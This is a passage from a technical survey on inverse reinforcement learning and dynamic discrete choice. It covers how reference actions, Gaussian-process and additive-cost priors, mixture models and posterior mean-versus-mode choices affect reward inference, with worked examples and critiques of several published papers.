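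Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated model of firms entering and leaving a market. Researchers usually identify such a model by setting one unknown to zero: the entry cost, the fixed cost of operating, or the scrap value a firm recovers when it leaves. If they wrongly set the fixed cost to zero, operating looks too profitable, and the estimated entry costs and scrap values must be too high to explain why firms don't all enter and stay. The model then exaggerates the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of the entry cost. If they set the scrap value to zero, estimated entry costs can be negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign.

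Their second case uses data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study by Scott had set some of the costs of changing land use to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used resale prices to measure what each field is worth to its owner, which gave them the value function that choices alone don't determine. They then rejected Scott's restrictions. The models with and without those restrictions predicted the same long-run response to crop prices, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting.

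Kang calls the reference action "a normalization, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which preferences over actions the model can represent. That holds when fitting behaviour in one environment. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, applies a stricter test: a prediction is independent of the convention only if every equivalent version of the model gives the same answer. Gao calls setting the value of the outside option in dynamic discrete choice "famously *not* free". The farmland case supports Gao's test, since the same convention was harmless for one prediction and misleading for the other.

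Some comparisons need no reference value. Magnac and Thesmar show that the data determine the difference in value between two plans. The first plan takes action a now, the reference action next and the best actions afterwards. The second takes the reference action twice and then the best actions. In the example, starting from L, switching and then staying is worth 0.45 more than staying twice under both the true and the inferred reward.

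When several agents respond to each other, fixing the reward of one action can make predictions wrong even if the change being studied only adds an amount to the rewards. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, explains that a change in one firm's payoffs changes its behaviour, which affects its rivals much as a change in the transition probabilities would.

### Bayesian estimation and PolicyWalk

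Bayesian economists usually put their prior on a short list of payoff parameters θ, such as a running cost per mile and a replacement cost, rather than on a separate reward for every state and action. The assumed form of the payoff function then supplies the missing restrictions.

An MCMC sampler for θ ordinarily requires as much planning per proposal as PolicyWalk. Imai, Jain and Ching (2009) avoid this in *Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* by solving the agent's planning problem and sampling the parameters at the same time.

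1. Propose new parameters θ* near the current ones.
2. Estimate the expected future values at θ* and at the current parameters by averaging value functions stored from earlier iterations, giving more weight to those computed at similar parameters.
3. Use these estimates to compute the likelihoods, and accept or reject θ* in the usual way.
4. Apply the Bellman equation once at θ*, and store the resulting value function for later iterations.

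Early decisions to accept or reject use poor estimates of the values, but the estimates improve as stored value functions accumulate. Imai and colleagues prove that the samples converge to the true posterior. The proof is harder than usual because each step depends on the whole history of the walk, so the sequence isn't a Markov chain. In simulations of firms that differed from one another, the method ran about five times as fast as a conventional maximum-likelihood method and was more accurate.

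PolicyWalk also reuses earlier work, but it tests each proposal with exact values. This reuse saves computation because one deterministic policy often stays optimal over a range of rewards. With the economists' shocks, the choice probabilities change whenever any action gap changes, so the shortcut no longer works.

The method of Imai and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because it needs earlier proposals close to the current one, and these become scarce as the number of parameters J grows. Their proof requires N × h^(9J) to grow without limit, where N is the number of stored value functions in the average and h is the width of the region that counts as close. With four parameters, halving h means multiplying N by at least 2^36, or about 69 billion. This condition is sufficient but may be far stricter than necessary. Even so, the method suits a payoff function with a few parameters better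 than a table with 400 separate rewards.

*Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Serially Correlated Unobserved State Variables* (Norets, 2009) deals with shocks that persist. A bus engine that is unusually expensive to run this month will probably be expensive next month too, so the choices are no longer independent given the reward and the recorded states. Computing the exact likelihood then requires integrating over every unobserved shock, and in Rust's data this integral can have more than 200 dimensions. Norets's sampler draws the shocks along with the parameters, which avoids the integral. It also estimates future values from the nearest earlier parameter draws instead of a weighted average over a region. Norets reports that ignoring persistence can seriously distort the estimates.

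### Anchor actions in machine learning

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif et al., 2020) brought the reference action into inverse reinforcement learning under the name "anchor action". The method first estimates the demonstrator's policy with a neural network. It then finds the Q-values of the anchor action by solving a decision problem in which that action is the only one available, and uses the policy to compute the Q-values of the other actions. It subtracts the discounted future value from each Q-value to get the reward.

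They prove that this recovers the true reward if the anchor's reward is right and the policy and transitions are known exactly. Errors in the estimated policy matter more for a patient demonstrator. When the weight on entropy is 1, the policy's contribution to their error bound is 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the log-probabilities, or 20 times that error at γ = 0.9. The method also needs the logarithm of the anchor's probability in every state, which is hard to estimate where the demonstrator almost never takes that action.

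In simulations, Geng and colleagues' method recovered rewards more accurately than three others. They designed the simulations so that the anchor action had zero reward, and they warn that the method may fail when this assumption is false. It is false, for example, when the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state, because doing nothing in a good state still earns that state's reward.

They also studied 11 airlines' decisions about whether to enter 1,770 city-pair markets, with "not entering" as the anchor. The five markets with the highest estimated rewards for American Airlines all involved Dallas, which is plausible because Dallas is its largest hub. Their estimates also predicted entry better than a rival method did. But predictive accuracy can't confirm the anchor, because potential shaping changes the rewards without changing the predicted decisions.

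Recent papers treat inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice as one field. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces both to the same equations for values and choice probabilities, and selects a reward by fixing its average under a reference distribution over actions. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the reference action to differ from state to state, which helps when no single action has a known reward in every state.

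### When the reference action is natural

The action whose reward is fixed is usually not buying, not entering or doing nothing. This works well when the reward for abstaining does not depend on the agent's state. For example, a company that has never operated in a market earns nothing there by staying out, whatever the demand.

The assumption is harder to justify when the state itself brings benefits or costs. Not buying a car this year has a higher reward for someone who already owns a new one. A firm that does nothing while in a market still earns revenue and pays its fixed costs. Fixing the reward of leaving the market isn't safe either, because scrap values can depend on the state. Kalouptsidi and colleagues report that scrap values varied dramatically in shipping, where data on demolition prices exist.

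An observer can sometimes measure the reference payoff instead of assuming it, at least in the states the data cover. In the entry model of Imai and colleagues, for example, the data include the profits of firms that stay in the market.

If the reference payoff is uncertain, a Bayesian observer can give it a prior instead of fixing it. In the two-state example, the switching cost in L equals g(R) − g(L) − 0.6. An observer who believes that the payoff of staying is 1 higher in R than in L, with a standard deviation of 0.5, would estimate the switching cost as 0.4 with the same standard deviation, however many choices it had seen. If the observer instead fixed g(R) and g(L) at zero, its posterior would concentrate around −0.6 as it saw more choices.

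## Priors with structure: Gaussian processes, additive action costs and mixtures

Fixing the reward of one action in every state requires assuming a number for each state, and observers often have no good source for those numbers. They may still know that similar states tend to have similar rewards, or that an action lowers the reward by about the same amount in every state. A prior can express this knowledge by making rewards depend on one another, as the Ising prior of the 2007 paper did for neighbouring states.

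### Gaussian processes over states

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions. The values of the function at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The user chooses the mean, usually zero, and a kernel k(x,x'), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x'. A common choice is

k(x,x') = σ² exp(−½ Σ_j w_j (x_j − x'_j)²)

Here x_j is the j-th feature of a state, σ² is the variance of each reward, and w_j controls how quickly the similarity fades as feature j changes. With one feature, σ = 1 and w = 1, the rewards of two states have a correlation of 0.61 if their features differ by 1, and 0.01 if they differ by 3. An observer who learns that one state has a reward of 2 would expect a reward of about 1.2 in a state whose feature differs by 1, and about 0 in a state whose feature differs by 3.

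Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, put this prior on a reward that depends only on state. They assume the entropy-maximising demonstrator with λ = 1. They state that a complete stochastic policy determines the reward uniquely under this model, but the results of Cao and colleagues imply that this is true only in some environments, and then only up to a constant.

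The method returns a single reward rather than a posterior. It searches for the most probable combination of rewards and kernel settings, so it learns which features matter while it fits the demonstrations. To reduce computation, it treats only the rewards at a subset of states as unknown and sets every other reward to the Gaussian process's mean prediction from those. Inverting the covariance matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the subset's size.

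Learning the kernel settings could lead the search towards a reward of zero everywhere, because the prior density of n zero rewards is proportional to σ^(−n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. Levine and colleagues prevent this with a further prior on the kernel settings.

Their main test used 32 × 32 grids containing coloured objects. The true reward was positive in cells that were both within three cells of one colour and within two cells of another, negative in cells near only the first colour, and zero elsewhere. A weighted sum of distances can't represent this reward. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the best policy for the inferred reward did as well as the best policy for the true one, both on the original grid and on new grids with the objects rearranged. The method was also tested in a driving simulator, where the demonstrator drove fast except near police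 vehicles. It did only modestly better than competing methods on the original road when the features were discrete, but much better on new roads.

This is a stronger test than those in the 2007 paper because it uses new environments, where a reward that relies on the wrong features can fail even if it fits the original behaviour. However, Levine and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and they expect linear methods to do about as well when good features are already available. They note that a Gaussian process also gives a variance for each predicted reward, which a cautious agent could use, but their method uses only the mean.

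### A separate process for each action

Qiao and Beling (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, let the reward depend on the action by giving each action its own independent Gaussian process over the states. The prior therefore correlates the reward for staying in one state with the reward for staying in similar states, but not with the reward for switching. The kernel they print lacks a minus sign, so as written the covariance would grow with distance.

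They compare actions in pairs. The probability that the demonstrator prefers a to b is

Φ((Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and σ now measures the noise in the comparison. With σ = 1, the gaps of 0.3 and 1.1 in the example with states L and R give probabilities of 0.58 and 0.78, close to the Boltzmann values of 0.57 and 0.75.

Qiao and Beling compute the Q-values under the observed policy instead of finding the optimal policy for each candidate reward. The Q-values are then linear in the reward, and finding the most probable reward becomes a convex problem. The shortcut is exact only for rewards that make the observed actions optimal.

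The same paper has a simpler method for state-only rewards, which uses a Gaussian prior and assumes the demonstrator never makes mistakes. It needs a nonzero prior mean. With a mean of zero, shrinking any permitted reward towards zero makes it more probable, so the search either ends at the useless all-zero reward or has no solution.

In their first test, Qiao and Beling gave the methods a complete policy on grids of up to 900 squares, and every inferred reward reproduced it. On the largest grid, finding a policy by reinforcement learning took 35 seconds with the Gaussian-process reward and 75 seconds with Ng and Russell's. Qiao and Beling suggest that their methods tend to shape the reward, which would explain the speed. But a shaped reward differs from the demonstrator's, so fast learning isn't evidence that the method recovered the demonstrator's reward.

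When the methods were given only some trajectories, learners using the Gaussian-process reward reached the demonstrator's goal more often, especially when there were few trajectories. Qiao and Beling also simulated an underpowered car that has to rock its way out of a valley. They observed the demonstrator in half the states and predicted the rewards in the rest. The resulting policies got the car out about as quickly as policies trained on the true reward.

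Smoothness across states doesn't help to divide the switching cost in the two-state example. Every reward that fits both gaps has switching costs of 0.4 + u in L and 0.4 − u in R, for some number u. The reward for staying is then 1 + u higher in R than in L, and the reward for switching is 1 + 3u higher. Suppose each action has its own process, with correlation ρ between the two states. The prior then favours the u that minimises

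(1 + u)² + (1 + 3u)²

The minimum is at u = −0.4 for every ρ, so the costs are 0 and 0.8, as under the independent prior. A higher ρ only makes the observer more certain of these costs. If each reward has a prior variance of 1, the posterior standard deviation of the cost in L falls from 0.45 at ρ = 0 to 0.14 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, the true cost of 0.4 is almost three standard deviations from the centre of the posterior.

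### A state part and an action part

The prior above lacks a link between different actions in the same state. An observer can supply one by writing

R(s,a) = r(s) + d(s,a)

and giving r and d independent Gaussian processes with variances σ_r² and σ_d². Covariances of independent parts add, so a kernel k over states, scaled so that k(s,s) = 1, becomes a kernel over state-action pairs:

K((s,a),(s',a')) = σ_r² k(s,s') + σ_d² k(s,s') [a = a']

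The bracket is 1 if the actions are the same and 0 otherwise. The rewards of two different actions in the same state have a correlation of σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ_d²). Setting σ_r to zero gives Qiao and Beling's prior, and setting σ_d to zero gives a state-only prior like that of Levine and colleagues. In continuous environments, Bajgar and colleagues put a Gaussian-process prior directly on state-action pairs, and a kernel of this form would fit there.

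Take k to be zero between L and R, so that only the link between actions matters. With unlimited demonstrations, the posterior centres on

u = −2h/(1 + 4h), with h = σ_d²/(2σ_r² + σ_d²)

| σ_r²/σ_d² | Switching cost at L | Switching cost at R | Reward for staying in R minus staying in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
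| True reward | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

When σ_r is large, rewards can differ between states with almost no penalty, and the prior mainly keeps d small. The demonstrations fix the total of the two costs at 0.8, and splitting this total equally keeps d smallest. This estimate is correct because the true costs happen to be equal. The observer's uncertainty about the cost in L stays at roughly σ_d, however many choices it sees.

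Setting σ_d to zero gives state-only rewards. For a fixed set of demonstrations, shrinking σ_d towards zero moves the posterior to the state-only fit, where the estimate of R's advantage is too high, at about 1.35. But if σ_d is small and fixed, enough demonstrations will move the posterior away from that fit and towards the bottom rows of the table. An observer who thinks actions hardly matter therefore does better with a small σ_d than with zero.

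### Costs that depend only on the action

A stricter prior assumes that each action has the same cost in every state:

R(s,a) = r(s) − κ(a)

In the two-state example, let staying cost nothing and switching cost κ. Write D for V*(R) − V*(L). The two gaps are then

0.5D − κ = 0.3 in L, in favour of switching

0.5D + κ = 1.1 in R, in favour of staying

Adding them gives D = 1.4, and subtracting them gives κ = 0.4. The best action in each state leads to R, so the future terms cancel from the difference in values, which leaves D = r(R) − r(L) + κ. So r(R) − r(L) is 1, the true advantage. The rewards are determined up to an added constant, and this result doesn't depend on the prior distributions of r and κ, as long as they allow these values.

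Cao and colleagues showed that an unrestricted state-action reward has one free direction per state. The additive form removes all but one of them if no shaping function other than a constant keeps the reward in that form. This condition holds when the actions are "stay" and "switch", but it can fail if they are relabelled "go to L" and "go to R". The expected value of any function c at the next state is then c(R) − c(L) higher for "go to R" in both states. An observer could therefore explain the same choices by a higher reward in R combined with a higher cost of going there.

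The relabelled model can't fit the example, because it predicts the same preference for "go to R" in both states, but the gaps are 0.3 and 1.1. Deciding which actions count as the same in different states is part of the assumption.

With 100 states and four actions, the additive model has 100 state rewards and three free costs, while the policy supplies 300 numbers. Most policies won't fit, so an observer can test the assumption. It looks for a function v and costs κ that satisfy, for some reference action a₀,

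gap between a and a₀ in s = κ(a₀) − κ(a) + γ(E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,a₀])

in all states. Large errors in the least-squares solution, beyond what sampling noise would produce, would show that costs vary between states.

Such a test is impossible with only two states and two actions, because the additive model fits any pair of gaps. Suppose a demonstrator's switching cost is 0.1 in L and 0.7 in R, and staying in R is worth 0.7 more than staying in L. The gaps are again 0.3 and 1.1, so the observer again infers a cost of 0.4 and an advantage of 1, and both are wrong. In general, the inferred cost is the average of the two true costs, and R's inferred advantage is too high by half the difference between the cost in R and the cost in L. Observing the demonstrator at a second discount factor would expose the error. At γ = 0, this demonstrator switches from L with probability 0.475, but the additive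 model predicts 0.401.

Equal costs would be a poor assumption for a firm deciding whether to be in a market. If L means "out" and R means "in", the cost of leaving R is minus the firm's scrap value, so equal costs would mean that a firm pays as much to leave as it paid to enter. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, point out that standard data can't separate a firm's fixed cost, entry cost and scrap value.

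The additive prior is also a Gaussian process if r and κ are Gaussian. *Additive Kernels for Gaussian Process Modeling* (2011) proves that when a kernel is a sum of kernels on separate inputs, the functions drawn from the process are sums of functions of those inputs. Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen extend the idea in *Additive Gaussian Processes* (2011) to parts that depend on several inputs at once, and learn the kernel's settings from the data. They apply it to ordinary regression, but the same construction lets an observer add a small term d(s,a) to the additive prior, so that an action's cost can vary somewhat from state to state. The observer then uses the cost learned in well-observed states as the starting guess for all other states.

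### Joint priors on rewards and policies

The priors above concern the reward alone and leave the link between reward and behaviour fixed. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a prior on rewards and policies together. They draw a reward from a distribution ξ(R) and then a policy from a distribution ψ(π|R), so the posterior density of a reward is proportional to

ξ(R) ∫ Π_t π(a_t|s_t) dψ(π|R)

If ψ puts all its probability on the Boltzmann policy for one known α, this reduces to the 2007 model with its normaliser restored. Spreading ψ over many values of α represents an observer who doesn't know how careful the demonstrator is. ψ could also give probability to policies that aren't Boltzmann, such as every policy whose value is within ε of the best.

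Their basic sampler draws each proposed reward and α from the prior, so the prior cancels and the acceptance probability should depend only on the likelihoods. The printed algorithm also divides by the prior density. This makes no difference for rewards, whose prior is uniform, but it would replace the gamma prior on α with a flat one.

They tested the method on random MDPs and random mazes with Boltzmann demonstrators, averaging over 100 runs. The best policy for the inferred reward lost less value than the demonstrator's policy, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. An observer can outperform a demonstrator because it can learn their preferences without copying the demonstrator's mistakes. A second sampler, which also inferred the sequence of rewards the demonstrator received, was less consistent. On average, Ng and Russell's method, PolicyWalk's model and a game-theoretic method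 didn't improve on the demonstrator.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis blame PolicyWalk's result on its restrictive prior, but they also implemented the 2007 likelihood without the normaliser, and that omission is at least as plausible a cause. It is also unclear how far the experiments test state-action rewards, because the paper describes true rewards for every state-action pair, but the prior used for inference, as written, has one factor per state.

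Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, contrast this model with one built in the opposite order, from a prior on policies and a distribution over rewards for each policy. In that model, the demonstrations directly update the distribution over policies, and the relative probabilities of rewards that fit the same policy depend only on the conditional prior. This makes the role of the prior easy to see, but the model is hard to compute with because the observer has to consider every reward for which a policy is close to optimal. They adapted both models to environments with unknown transitions. In blackjack, gridworlds and noughts and crosses, their versions outperformed most of the methods that were given the transitions.

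The policy-first model comes from *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), a follow-up by Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf. The paper also replaces independent Beta priors on the rewards with a Dirichlet prior, which makes all rewards non-negative and sum to one. This only partly separates the reward from α, although the stated advantage is a clear separation. In the first two-state MDP, rewards of 0 and 1 with α = 2 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0.25 and 0.75 with α = 4, and both pairs sum to one.

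### Demonstrators with different rewards

Demonstrations often come from several people, and fitting one reward to all of them can produce preferences that none of them has. Suppose half the demonstrators in the first two-state MDP have rewards of 0 and 1, and the other half have rewards of 1 and 0, all with α = 2. Each spends about 73% of its time in the state it likes. Most choices in either state therefore come from demonstrators who prefer that state, and the pooled choices are to stay 61% of the time. An observer who fits one additive reward concludes that the demonstrators are indifferent between the states and have a switching cost of 0.22, although none of them has a switching cost.

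Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, give each trajectory one reward and let several trajectories share it. Their prior is a Dirichlet process, which doesn't fix the number of rewards. If trajectories are added one at a time, each joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a concentration parameter ν. With ν = 1 and groups of six and three, the tenth trajectory joins the larger group with probability 0.6, joins the smaller with probability 0.3, and starts a new group with probability 0.1. Each new group draws its reward R(s,a) from an ordinary independent prior.

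The sampler alternates between two steps. It first proposes a new group for each trajectory and accepts or rejects the change depending on how well the current and proposed groups' rewards explain that trajectory. It then moves each group's reward along the gradient of its posterior, adds noise, and accepts or rejects the result. For a new demonstrator, the observer can use a prior that includes both the existing groups and the possibility of a new reward.

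They compared the Dirichlet-process method with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each trajectory's group and refitting the rewards, and needs a maximum number of groups set in advance. In a highway simulator with three driving styles and three trajectories of each, the average loss in value was 0.35 for the Dirichlet-process method and 0.52 for fitting each trajectory separately. For expectation-maximisation, it was 0.89 with a maximum of six groups and 4.53 with a maximum of three, the true number, because the method often settled on a poor grouping.

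In a version of the game *Mario Bros*, four players with different styles each provided three trajectories. Choi and Kim's method sorted these into five groups. It put one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert's and left one of the enemy killer's alone in a group. The inferred rewards matched the players' styles. For example, the coin collector's reward was positive for collecting coins and negative for killing enemies. Some of the features in this test depended on the action, such as moving left or right. The features in the highway test described only collisions, lanes and speeds, so that test provides little evidence about action-dependent rewards.

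Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same kind of prior to single steps instead of whole trajectories. Each group of steps has a subgoal, a state with a positive reward while all others have zero. They consider only states that the demonstrator visited, so they can solve the MDP once for each of these before sampling begins. (They print the probability of a subgoal with a sum over the likelihoods of its steps, but Bayes' rule requires their product.)

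Their tests used a 20 × 20 grid. When a single reward generated the data, the new method reproduced the demonstrated actions as well as three older ones, including the 2007 method. Its preparation took 15.3 seconds, compared with about half a second for the 2007 method, but each iteration took 0.21 seconds instead of 3.27, so its total time was lower after five iterations. When the demonstrator visited four subgoals in a loop and returned to the start, the new method found all four subgoals, while the older methods never settled on a good fit.

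A single state-only reward can't explain the loop, because an agent that can stay put has no reason to keep leaving the best state. A single state-action reward could explain it by rewarding each move around the loop, but Michini and How didn't test one. They also scored the methods on the same steps used for fitting, so the results don't show which explanation would better predict new steps.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) also lets the reward change during a trajectory, but fixes the number of rewards in advance and uses observed context to estimate which one is active at each step. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most methods that infer several rewards can handle only discrete states.

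### Correct groups with the wrong rewards

Sorting trajectories into the right groups doesn't guarantee finding the right rewards. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) built on Choi and Kim's model, using a state-only reward that was a weighted sum of 16 features. The experiment used a 10 × 10 grid of coloured objects and 20 trajectories, half from an agent that liked red and half from one that liked blue. After 500 sweeps through the data, the sampler had sorted all 20 trajectories correctly. A run with a different random seed still had three groups instead of two after 300 sweeps.

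The average distance between the true and inferred weights, after scaling both to length 1, was 1.355. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are 1.414 apart, so the inferred weights pointed in nearly unrelated directions. A baseline that fitted one reward to everybody did better, at 1.194. The paper says that the two errors measure different things and that the important weights came out accurately, but the second claim is hard to reconcile with a distance of 1.355. The default grid had no blue objects, so choices there couldn't have revealed the weight on blue, which may account for part of the error.

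With a third type of agent, the grouping score fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random grouping would achieve. According to the paper, the sampler found three groups in every run, but on one grid it found them only briefly and kept merging two of them. The types behaved too similarly on these grids for the sampler to separate them reliably.

Katupilla and Lakshminath also divided the trajectories among several processors. With eight processors, the sampler ran 4.79 times as fast, but the grouping score fell from 0.80 to 0.14. After each sweep, the program treated two groups as the same only if their weights agreed to within a millionth, while a typical step changed the weights by about a hundredth. Groups that should have matched were therefore kept separate, and the number of groups grew. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose updating all the weights in one place,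 which would avoid the mismatch.

### How a wrong structure would show

Each prior predicts a pattern that an observer can look for in the demonstrations.

| Prior | Assumption | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process over states | States with similar features have similar rewards | Prediction errors cluster around particular states |
| r(s) + d(s,a) with a small σ_d | The action changes the reward only slightly | Fitting the choices needs values of d much larger than σ_d |
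| r(s) − κ(a) | Each action costs the same everywhere | No v and κ reproduce the gaps in all states |
| One reward per trajectory | A demonstrator's reward doesn't change during a trajectory | The early part of a trajectory predicts the later part badly |
| One subgoal per step | The order of the steps carries no information | Recent choices help to predict the next one, even when the state is known |

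The last two signs can also distinguish a mixture from a switching cost. In the pooled example, a demonstrator now in state 2 stays with probability 0.73 if it likes state 2 and 0.27 if it doesn't, and its earlier choices indicate which. If everyone shared one reward with a switching cost, earlier choices would not help predict whether the demonstrator stays once the current state was known. To make this comparison, the observer has to keep track of who produced each trajectory and needs trajectories of more than one step.

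None of these signs can reveal a wrong choice among rewards that produce the same behaviour. In the two-state example, the separate processes for each action and the additive costs both fit the demonstrator perfectly, but one gives leaving L a cost of 0 and the other a cost of 0.4.

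## Choosing one reward or one policy from the posterior

An agent can follow only one policy, even when its posterior allows many rewards. Ramachandran and Amir average the rewards over the posterior and plan for that average, while Choi and Kim plan for the most probable reward. Later researchers look for policies that do tolerably well under nearly all the plausible rewards. These methods can lead to different actions from the same posterior.

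### The optimal policy for the mean reward

Ramachandran and Amir define a policy's loss in a state as V*(s,R) − V^π(s,R). They prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward, E[R].

The proof uses the fact that the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the reward. The average of V^π(s,R) over the posterior is therefore the value of π under the average reward, and the expected loss in state s is

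E[V*(s,R)] − V^π(s,E[R])

The first term doesn't depend on π, so the best policy is the one with the largest value under E[R]. The optimal policy for E[R] has the largest value in every state, so it minimises the expected loss summed over all states.

The theorem also holds for state-action rewards. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, write the expected return as

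Σ_s,a u(s,a) R(s,a)

where u(s,a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit t steps away counting as γ^t. In the example with states L and R, an agent that starts in L, switches and then stays has u(L, switch) = 1 and u(R, stay) = 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. Its return is −0.4 + 1 = 0.6, as before. The visit counts depend on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward, so averaging over rewards again just replaces R with its mean.

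This saves a lot of work, because the agent can solve one MDP instead of testing every policy against every sampled reward. But the lowest expected loss may still be high. In the L and R example, suppose the agent has the Gaussian prior (σ = 1) and unlimited demonstrations at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0, staying and switching in L are equally good under the mean reward, and each has an expected loss of about 0.18.

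### Why the theorem fails for other norms

Ramachandran and Amir define the policy loss as the p-norm of the losses in all states, and claim more generally that the mean reward gives the best policy for every p. The proof covers p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the losses. With p = 2 the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the maximum norm is the largest loss in any state. Neither is linear, and the claim is false for both.

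For a counterexample, take two states in which every action ends the task, and two equally likely rewards.

| Action | Loss under reward 1 | Loss under reward 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in state 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B, in state 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| C, in state 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D, in state 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.60 |

The mean reward favours A and C. The next table gives the expected norm for each of the four policies.

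| Policy | p = 1 | p = 2 | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B and C | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| A and D | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| B and D | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

With A and C, the agent makes a mistake in one state whichever reward is true, while with B and C it makes two mistakes under reward 1 and none under reward 2. The maximum norm counts only the larger of two mistakes made under the same reward, so it favours policies whose mistakes occur under the same reward. B and C beats A and C for any p above about 1.08, not only under the maximum norm. The same can happen with state-only rewards if each action leads to its own final state and the rewards belong to those states.

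The error doesn't affect the 2007 experiments, which measured policy loss only with p = 1. It also doesn't matter if the goal is the highest expected return from a known distribution of starting states. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which trains a model to predict rewards from behaviour, restates the theorem for expected return alone. But an agent that has to be reliable in its worst state can't depend on the mean reward.

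### Choi and Kim's case for the most probable reward

Choi and Kim object that the optimal policy for the mean reward can contradict the demonstrations. In their example, five states form a chain and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns it to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the first action is best everywhere. The observer sees the best action in every state and has to infer only the two end rewards, which it knows lie between 0 and 1.

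With a Gaussian prior centred on the true rewards, the policy for the posterior mean still chose to return in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, it chose to return in the two leftmost states. The policy for the posterior mode was correct with both priors.

The Gaussian version of this example favours the mode because its prior peaks at the true rewards, 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right. The prior has a standard deviation of 1, and restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 leaves the peak in place but moves the means to 0.47 and 0.54. If an agent that tries to move past an end stays where it is, moving right from the leftmost state is best only when the right-hand reward is at least 3.9 times the left-hand one. The mode therefore gives the right policy before any demonstrations, while the mean gives the wrong one. The uniform version doesn't give the mode this advantage, so it is better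 evidence for Choi and Kim's point.

They attribute the result to averaging over rewards that are inconsistent with the behaviour, and the geometry supports this explanation. The rewards that make a given policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so any average of them also makes that policy optimal. The posterior mean can contradict the demonstrated policy only because the Boltzmann likelihood leaves some probability on rewards under which the demonstrator made mistakes. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the demonstrator makes mistakes.

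Choi and Kim find the mode by gradient ascent on the posterior. They prove that Q* is differentiable for almost every reward. The derivative of Q*(s,a) with respect to the reward of another state-action pair is the discounted number of visits to that pair after taking a in s and then acting optimally. The likelihood therefore raises the rewards of pairs that the demonstrated action leads to more often than the alternatives do.

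Each gradient requires an optimal policy and a matrix inversion. The program stores these results, along with the inequalities that define the rewards for which each policy is optimal. If a new reward satisfies a stored set of inequalities, the program reuses the old policy and its derivatives. Reusing them made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast. The search can stop at a local maximum.

### How the mode and the mean compared

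Choi and Kim tested both estimates on grids divided into square regions, each with its own reward weight. The observer had ten 50-step trajectories from an optimal demonstrator. The table gives the distance between the true and inferred weights, and how much value the resulting policy lost under the true reward.

| Prior | States | Weights | Weight error, mean | Weight error, mode | Value lost, mean | Value lost, mode |
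|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 24 × 24 | 36 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian | 24 × 24 | 144 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian | 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian | 32 × 32 | 256 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Uniform | 24 × 24 | 36 | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 24 × 24 | 144 | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Uniform | 32 × 32 | 64 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
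| Uniform | 32 × 32 | 256 | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

Choi and Kim's claim that the mode is consistently better holds only with the Gaussian prior, the distribution they drew the true weights from. With the uniform prior, the mode's weights were further from the true weights in every case, although its policy lost less value in three of four cases.

Under the Gaussian prior, the posterior mode had a slightly lower weight error than the posterior mean. This is surprising because the exact posterior mean minimizes expected squared error when the prior and likelihood are correct. The sampler may not have converged, as it needed far more computing time than the gradient method. The mismatch between the optimal demonstrator and the Boltzmann demonstrator assumed by the likelihood may also explain the result.

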